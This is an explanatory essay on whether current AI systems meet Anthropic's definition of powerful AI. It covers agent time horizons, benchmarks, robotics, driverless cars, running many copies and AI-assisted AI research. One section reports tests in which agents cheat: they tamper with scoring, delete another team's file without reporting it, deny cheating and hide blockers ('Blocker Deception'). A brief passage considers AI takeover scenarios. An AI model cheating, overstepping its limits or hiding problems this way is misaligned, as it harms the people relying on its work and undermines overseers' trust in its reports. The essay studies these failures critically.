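An imaginary agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has exactly a 50% chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task, because the logarithm in the formula is zero. For an 80% chance, the odds of success have to be four to one, so s × log₂(h ÷ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 shows that the task length has to be halved 2.31 times, which reduces 16 hours to about 3.2. Anyone who wants four successes out of five should therefore give this agent a morning's work, though its headline figure is two working days. For a 99% chance, the formula gives a task length of less than five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, since it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to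 measure them accurately.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits what a user can gain by trying again. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, five attempts at a task would give a 97% chance of at least one success. But an agent that always fails at a third of the tasks can't complete more than two-thirds of them, however many times it tries.

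The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. Anthropic's phrase "hours, days, or even weeks" could therefore refer either to the time an agent spends running or to the amount of work it does.

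### From five hours to a working week

By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that guess was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

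In November METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them far longer than the earlier ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the 50% horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The average since 2019 had been a doubling every seven months. If the newer pace held, the horizon would grow from one working week to four in about seven months.

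The level is much less certain than the pace. METR marked every figure above 16 hours on the older set of tasks as unreliable, because models could already do nearly all of those tasks. The interval for Cotra's 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times are also uncertain. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The times for the other 26 were estimates, as are most of the times in the November set.

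*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at a 40-hour work week could be 17 or 92 hours.

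Equal proportional gains in time horizon may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is close to what METR assumed, so this objection applies more to the earlier part of the trend than to the recent part.

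### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any one of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step, a change that would be hard to notice in a single step, raises the completion rate to about 90%.

A week's work is much harder for an agent to complete than a 100-step task. At one step every 30 seconds, a 40-hour week takes 4,800 steps, and an agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step would finish less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing, it would have to average no more than about one mistake it can't recover from in every 7,000 steps.

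Neither people nor agents work that accurately. Both notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the chance of finishing a job depends on the rate of mistakes left unfixed. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but fixes 90% of those mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. To have a 50% chance of finishing the whole week's work, it would need to fix about 98.6% of its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which fits this arithmetic.

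An agent can fix a mistake only if something shows that it made one. A programming error that causes a crash is obvious immediately, but a report based on a misread table still looks fine when it's finished. An agent can also rewrite a bad paragraph, but it can't undo some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email to every customer. Agents can work longest without failing in software, partly because mistakes there are easier to notice and undo.

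### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, can be scored automatically and need no knowledge of the organisation. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelance contractor, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including computer use and self-driving. Time horizons in those fields also grew exponentially, from different levels, and METR expects them to differ by factors of hundreds or more across all paid work.

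OpenAI has published figures from its own research staff. For jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents managed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

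A METR-style curve through the middle of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, around a twentieth of a working week. The same calculation for March gives 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months, which is fast but slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is rough because it rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the bands, but the results suggest that agents got better at occasionally completing long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

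Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and concludes that the famous forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He is right that METR's number does not describe ordinary office work. But the ratios are less certain than they look, because the METR-based figures are extrapolated from a different benchmark index, and a researcher who intervenes to change the plan, or out of impatience, may spoil a run that would have succeeded.

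METR's November report also included a few tasks that cannot be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and that the researchers judged none of the tests useful. However, METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

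The two main benchmarks of paid remote work give very different results, largely because their tasks differ. In GDPval, which OpenAI built to cover 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in March that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the freelance projects described earlier, a stronger generation of models successfully completed only about one project in six by July. Each GDPval task comes with the necessary files and calls for one well-described product, such as a legal memo or a slide deck. The freelance projects are complete commissions, where a client would reject a file that is nearly right. A manager who can break a job into well-described pieces will get results closer to GDPval's, but breaking up the job is part of what an AI must do to fit the definition.

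### Two very large rewrites

Programmers have used agents on real jobs much longer than any task in METR's tests. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so the project also advertises its owner's model.

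That engineer can't have read all 535,000 lines, which would take about 45 days at 500 lines an hour, day and night. A translation doesn't need that kind of reading, because the new program should behave like the old one, and any difference is a sign that something needs repair. In the terms of the last calculation, the agent could therefore catch an unusually large share of its slips.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

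In both projects, agents produced weeks' or months' worth of skilled work with a person in charge throughout. An engineer decided that the rewrite was worth doing and answered for the result. OpenAI reports a similar arrangement in its September post *Research acceleration* (2026). Its system completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

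### Would a good employee do this?

Anthropic's definition compares the system with a "highly capable employee", who asks when something is unclear. Employers also expect an employee to do the job assigned and to admit when they couldn't. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, warns that AI agents can use their tools to cheat on tests.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was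 still using, and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

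No employer would keep someone who cheated on half of their assignments, and even the best rate, 0.8%, is a concern for an agent that works all day. If that rate held for every task, a firm that assigned 100 tasks would have a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating. Real tasks may offer fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but other tests have had worse results. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The problem also occurs outside tests designed to find it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

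A model that rarely cheats may still fail to report problems with its work. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

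This matters for the clause about asking for clarification. The payroll agent imagined earlier would stop to ask how the firm treats unpaid leave. An agent that couldn't find the leave rules, guessed, and handed over a finished program would be worse than one that gave up, because nobody would know to check. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently report a problem, but they don't do it reliably without such instructions.

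### Do today's systems have these two properties?

The best agents largely meet the interface requirement in Anthropic's definition. They use text, files, websites, the mouse and the keyboard at least as well as a competent person who is new to the software. The evidence for audio and live video is weaker, and "every interface" is a demanding standard, but this is probably the part of the definition that current systems come closest to meeting.

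How long an agent can work alone depends on the task. Where the goal is clear and the agent can test its own output, as in the Bun translation, agents already do jobs that would take a person weeks. On the everyday work of OpenAI's researchers, agents working without help seem to have less than an even chance of success beyond two or three hours, and in Epoch AI's trial no model met the employee standard on any task. No agent yet both works independently for weeks and reports problems as a good employee would. Being able to work for longer will not by itself make agents report problems, and it makes hidden problems more harmful because an agent can keep building on them for days.

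## Acting in the physical world

The last property in Anthropic's definition is control of physical equipment through digital connections. On a weak reading, a system only has to send the right commands to existing machines. On a strong reading, it has to do physical work as well as people do, such as rewiring an old house or lifting a patient out of bed. Anthropic's wording does not require the strong reading, but many people assume something like it when they hear that AI will surpass humans at everything.

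A system without a body can act through instruments, through robots and vehicles, or through people. The evidence is very different for each.

### Instruments and automated laboratories

An automated laboratory resembles a production line. One machine dispenses measured drops into small wells in a plastic plate, an arm carries the plate to an incubator, and another machine measures the result. An AI model receives a goal and a list of what the equipment can do, then designs an experiment. Ordinary software turns the design into machine commands, and the model uses the measurements to design the next round.

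Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a trial by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein cheaply in cell extract, without living cells. The team chose a green fluorescent protein, whose glow shows how much of it there is. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, and a program rejected any design that the equipment could not carry out. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, reported by another team.

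Ginkgo's staff did more than load the machines. When GPT-5 noted early on that identical mixtures were giving very different results, they reformulated some of the ingredients to fix this. Before the fourth round, they also improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave the model internet access and the rival team's paper. Costs then fell sharply, but the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to GPT-5. The record comes from tests that people ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. In the robots' tiny wells, the same recipe produced about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture.

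Even so, GPT-5, a general model that is now several generations old, chose tens of thousands of real experiments and learned from the results. Other laboratories have automated different parts of the work. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes AutoDNA, which coordinates more than 20 instruments through over 9,300 steps to store data in DNA. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can start from an empty room and plan the layout, the robots' skills and the experiments, though its full test was a single synthesis of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). A robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden identifies questions about baker's yeast, proposes experiments and evaluates the results, according to the university's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026).

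Connecting the equipment is often the slow part, because each device tends to have its own software. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which gives every device the same simple commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", and a file that lists its abilities and safety limits. In one early project, an agent at the quantum computing company QuEra wrote a controller for a laser that must hold a precise frequency. When the laser drifts off that frequency, the controller restores it without human help 99.3% of the time. These results come from Anthropic and its partners. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of AI agents, points out that a common interface can't make a model understand how fluids behave or when two arms will collide.

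Researchers at Genentech, a drug company, met this problem when foam in their protein samples caused errors. Claude treated the errors as software bugs, and the researchers had to guide it to recognise a physical fault. Google's laboratory agent made a subtler mistake, according to the Chinese news story *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026). The agent identified a molecule as an improvement, but control samples showed that the molecule wasn't recognising its target at all. The agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google's scientists still review the designs and supervise the robots.

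Knowing the science isn't enough to operate the equipment either. Zhu and Cai cite a 2025 study of atomic force microscopes, which probe a surface with a very fine tip. In that study, models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably operate the instrument well. People also have to fix breakdowns, though not always in the room. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories that run around the clock.

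### Robots that handle objects

Most general-purpose robots now use a *vision-language-action model*. It takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces a short series of movements. The robot carries them out, and the model then uses new camera images to produce the next series.

How well this works depends heavily on whether the robot has practised the task. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) gives results for π0.5, a well-known model of this kind. In tasks it had trained on, π0.5 took meat off a grill and put wine in a rack every time, but it never fitted a piece onto a square peg or sorted shapes into holes. On unfamiliar tasks, its average success rate was 24%. It sometimes closed a microwave door but failed at closing a laptop.

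A newer model did much better on real robots in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026). Over ten attempts at each task, it succeeded 92.5% of the time on short tasks of a kind it had trained on. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, it scored 82.5%, against 47.5% for the comparison model. But scores on the longer tasks include credit for each completed step. If the steps are independent, a robot that gets each one right 82.5% of the time would finish a three-step job, such as clearing a table, only about 56% of the time.

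These were benchmarks and controlled trials, not weeks of work in an unfamiliar home or a busy factory. A real kitchen can have poor light, wet plates, a sticking drawer and a small child in the way. Zhu and Cai conclude that robotics research has shown what robots can do within set limits, but not that they are reliable without supervision in open surroundings.

### Driverless cars

AI's best-documented physical skill is driving. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

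A comparison like this is difficult because companies must report every injury crash, while people leave about a third of theirs unreported. Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate, and also adjusts for which parts of each city its cars use. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from California data that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. This may make the cars look safer, since an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, but it can't explain the 93% drop in crashes that injured pedestrians.

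The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did its own analysis of an earlier period, leaving out duplicate reports and crashes too minor for anyone to have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

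Waymo's cars are very probably safer than human drivers on the streets they serve. But they keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days later, and the company paused freeway rides in every city. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that nobody was hurt, but that fixes made after similar incidents in May hadn't worked. Remote staff still help cars that run into trouble.

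Waymo was by then giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that it served 13 metropolitan areas in September. This is physical work at human level or better, on a commercial scale, but the system does only one job and can't, for example, change a tyre. Driving also avoids the hardest part of most manual work, which is handling objects.

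### People as the hands

An AI system can also ask, pay or persuade people to act for it. It sends instructions, and the person reports back in words or photographs. This avoids most of the limits of robots, because people have hands and common sense and can drive.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a model's guidance helps. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long as the other team on the tasks it completed, and only that team came close to getting the dog to fetch by itself. With only four people on each team, one unusually skilled person could have changed the result. In the Ginkgo trial, a model gave instructions more directly. GPT-5 ranked the extra ingredients it requested, and the staff bought those that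 suppliers sold. Most of the enzymes on its list weren't for sale, so they weren't used.

These people were willing colleagues, so their help doesn't show that a system could get strangers to do something tedious, expensive or illegal. A hired stranger may also be incompetent, lie about having finished, or call the police. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that in marketplaces where agents hire people, the agent can't see the worker's skill or motives and needs an independent way to check the work. ControlAI's draft bill still treats a system as independent when a person carries out its orders.

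### Why handling objects has lagged behind reasoning

Hans Moravec used evolution to explain the paradox discussed earlier. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and the ones that did it badly died. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard, but it may not be especially complicated. Picking up an egg feels easy because the difficult part is unconscious, which also makes it hard to write instructions for a machine to do it.

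Robots have much less training data than language models do. People filled the internet with text, but nobody was recording the forces in their fingertips, so developers have to collect such data specially, often by steering a robot through each task. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement. By seventeen, a person has been awake for about that long and can cope in almost any kitchen.

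Physical contact is another difficulty. A camera shows where a jar is, but not how heavy or slippery it is or how tight the lid is. A robot that misses by two millimetres can still drop a cloth into a basket, but it will jam a peg against the edge of its hole. The scores for π0.5 are consistent with this explanation, since peg insertion and shape sorting both need a close fit.

Mistakes also do more damage in the physical world. A model can try to prove a theorem hundreds of times, with Lean checking each attempt, and needs only one to work. A robot that can carry a glass safely only once in a hundred tries will break 99 glasses. Zhu and Cai observe that engineers can restore an earlier version of software but have no general way to undo actions in the physical world. Simulators let robots practise without breaking anything, but a robot can learn tricks that work only because the simulator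 gets friction slightly wrong.

The gap is closing, though from a low base. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 57.4% of attempts on RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. It improved most on unfamiliar combinations of tasks, which matter most for general usefulness. Driverless cars have gained experience even faster. Waymo added roughly 50 million driverless miles between March and June 2026, as many as the insurance institute's researchers had data on for the four years to 2024. More driving provides more examples of rare events, such as police roadblocks, but the failed fixes in May show that more data doesn't guarantee the cars will handle them.

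### What AI can speed up in making a drug

A hypothetical protein drug for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, would have to attach to a target on the cancer cells and kill them without harming the patient.

| Step | What better thinking can shorten | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Reading papers, comparing patients' data | New experiments where the data run out |
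| Design the protein | Most of the work | Very little |
| Make it and test it on cells | Number of failed designs, analysis of results | Producing the protein, growing the cells |
| Test it in animals | Choice of doses and measurements | Waiting for harm to appear |
| Test it in patients | Trial design, choice of patients | Recruitment, treatment, waiting for relapses |
| Manufacture it | Recipe and process design | Building the plant, proving that each batch is the same |

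AI has already changed the design step. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets, work that can take a specialist weeks or months for each target. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs attached, compared with the usual 10–15%. The higher success rate also saves laboratory work, because a team that wants ten working candidates has to make about 83 designs if 12% succeed, but only about 36 if 28% do.

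Tests on cells come next. Google's Co-Scientist system has proposed existing drugs and combinations of drugs for this same leukaemia. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists then tested the proposals on cells in the laboratory, and experts guided the work and decided which experiments to run first. Tests on cells in a dish can't show whether a drug would damage a patient's liver, so success in them is little more than a reason to continue testing.

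OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that much of life science is limited by how fast researchers can repeat the cycle of experiment and revision, and that automated laboratories remove this limit. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) is more cautious, because each biomedical test is slow and only partly informative. OpenAI's argument works well for experiments that take a day in a plastic plate, but not for a trial of five-year survival, which takes five years unless doctors can find an earlier sign that predicts survival.

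Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, two of them spent thinking. An AI that thought instantly would cut the total to eight. It could help more by picking better candidates. If that raised the success rate in human trials from, say, one drug in ten to two in ten, each successful drug would need half as many trials, though each trial would take just as long. Reforming drug approval could save more time, but that is a political decision.

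Manufacturing also brings unexpected problems. GPT-5's best recipe yielded 90% less in a tiny well than in a small tube, and the change in scale from a tube to a factory tank is far bigger. A model can predict some of what will go wrong, but someone still has to run the process in the tank to find the rest.

### How much physical ability the policy arguments need

People who want powerful AI built quickly often promise new medicines. The weak reading is enough for that, provided there are also many automated laboratories and many patients. Promises of cheap housing or round-the-clock care for the elderly depend on robots that meet something like the strong reading. The case for staying ahead of a rival state in software or cyberattack doesn't depend on any physical ability.

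The case for restricting powerful AI depends less on physical skill than critics sometimes suppose. A system can break into computers or deceive people without a body, and if it helped someone make a weapon, that person could do the physical work. None of the three bills on superintelligence makes physical skill a condition. Physical skill does matter for the most extreme prediction, that AI could get rid of humanity and carry on alone, because power stations would still need repair and chip factories would still need running, which today's robots couldn't do. A system that could make people do this work could manage without robots, but it would still depend on those people. Forecasts about jobs also depend on physical skill. An accountant is exposed to AI that has none, while a plumber is largely protected until robots improve.

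On the weak reading, today's systems have this property. They can run laboratory instruments, robot arms and lasers that have a programming interface, and learn from the results, as long as people supply the materials and deal with foam, spills and breakages. Anthropic's wording requires only control, so needing this help doesn't disqualify them.

On the strong reading, today's systems fall far short, except at driving on mapped city streets. A robot that spent a month cooking, cleaning and fixing the occasional tap in homes it had never seen, with nobody on call to help, would be more convincing evidence against this assessment than better scores in simulated kitchens, which would not change it by themselves.

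## Many fast copies, and AI that improves AI

Anthropic's letter defines powerful AI as a single system, but a developer that had one could quickly run a great many copies. Each human expert takes decades to grow up and train, whereas a developer trains a model once and can then load the resulting file of weights onto as many chips as it owns. Training also takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips that trained the model can later run a very large number of copies.

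In his 2024 essay, Amodei described millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he used a figure of 50 million, and by June he was writing of a "virtual country of 100 million geniuses", with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on for weapons research, intelligence and science. Both figures are illustrations, but a rough calculation shows that millions of copies, at least, are realistic.

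### How many copies?

Models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- The developer has a million chips, each doing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
- Each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations, which is about right for a model that uses 200 billion weights per token, at two operations a weight.
- Each copy produces 100 tokens a second.

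Together the chips do 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Dividing by the operations per token gives 750 million tokens a second, enough for 7.5 million copies at 100 tokens a second each. Each copy writes about 4,500 words a minute, or 30 times the speed of ordinary speech, which is within Amodei's range. But writing speed is an imperfect measure of thinking speed, because a model may write pages to work out something that a person sees at a glance.

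Real numbers are lower. For every token, a chip has to fetch the weights and the record of that copy's work so far from memory, and it often sits idle meanwhile. Long records also take up memory, so fewer copies fit on each chip. The developer also needs chips for paying customers, experiments and training the next model. If only a third of the chips were free, and memory delays cut their output to a third, the total would fall to about 830,000.

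### Why a million copies don't do a million times the work

Copies of one model share its blind spots. If three people each get a question wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three copies that make the same mistakes would still be wrong 10% of the time after voting. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and a million more copies might well have failed them too. Extra copies help most when success is partly luck and a tool like the proof checker Lean can identify a correct answer.

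Copies also need to be coordinated. Ten workers who all have to talk to one another form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Managers and written plans reduce the talking, but they introduce delays and misunderstandings. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a team of ten does not get ten times as much done per hour as one person. Copies do have one advantage over human teams, because a developer who teaches the model a new skill teaches every copy.

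Then there are steps that nobody can hurry. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a law about them:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the job that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. A 100-day project might have 90 days of reading, analysis and writing and 10 days of waiting for a laboratory. If AI does the 90 days' work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9, which is about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only 10 times faster. Speeding up 99% of the job by 100 times, instead of 90%, would make it about 50 times faster, so automating the last awkward steps helps far more than making the easy ones quicker.

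Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. A team with almost unlimited capacity for thinking might reorganise the work, for example by preparing twenty experiments at once and running them side by side.

### The gap in Good's argument

AI research is the job where extra speed would matter most, because it produces better AI. In 1965, I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion from two premises: people can build a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is such an activity. These premises imply a series of ever better machines, but an explosion needs a third premise, that the improvements are large and come faster and faster.

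Having many fast copies of an AI doesn't guarantee that AI progress will accelerate. Better AI does research faster, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. If each round of research doubles both the AI's ability and the speed of research, the pace depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before. If it takes 1.5 times as much, each round lasts three-quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much, each round lasts 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though the AI keeps improving.

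*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build AI that is better still. It can begin well before any machine surpasses everyone at everything, because an assistant that saves researchers time already helps them build the next model. The evidence from 2026 is about this weaker form, in which AI assists human researchers.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

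Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports internal figures showing that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that the gain was so large, because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

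Tests with a fixed goal don't depend on anybody's impressions. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap closed. Two researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

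The evidence is weaker on how well AI can choose what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a poor comparison of human and machine judgement because it picked moments when the person had chosen badly, but the results do show that the models were improving.

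Anthropic concludes that people's remaining advantage is deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still set the direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, Anthropic considers the second most likely.

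### METR's assessment

Anthropic then let a small outside team from METR spend eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

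METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index covers mostly well-specified tasks, which AI does best. The case also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise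 no change of pace.

Secrecy is the larger difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, which makes its assessment more credible, but outsiders still have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

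Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it when progress reaches twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its review of Anthropic's risk report, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

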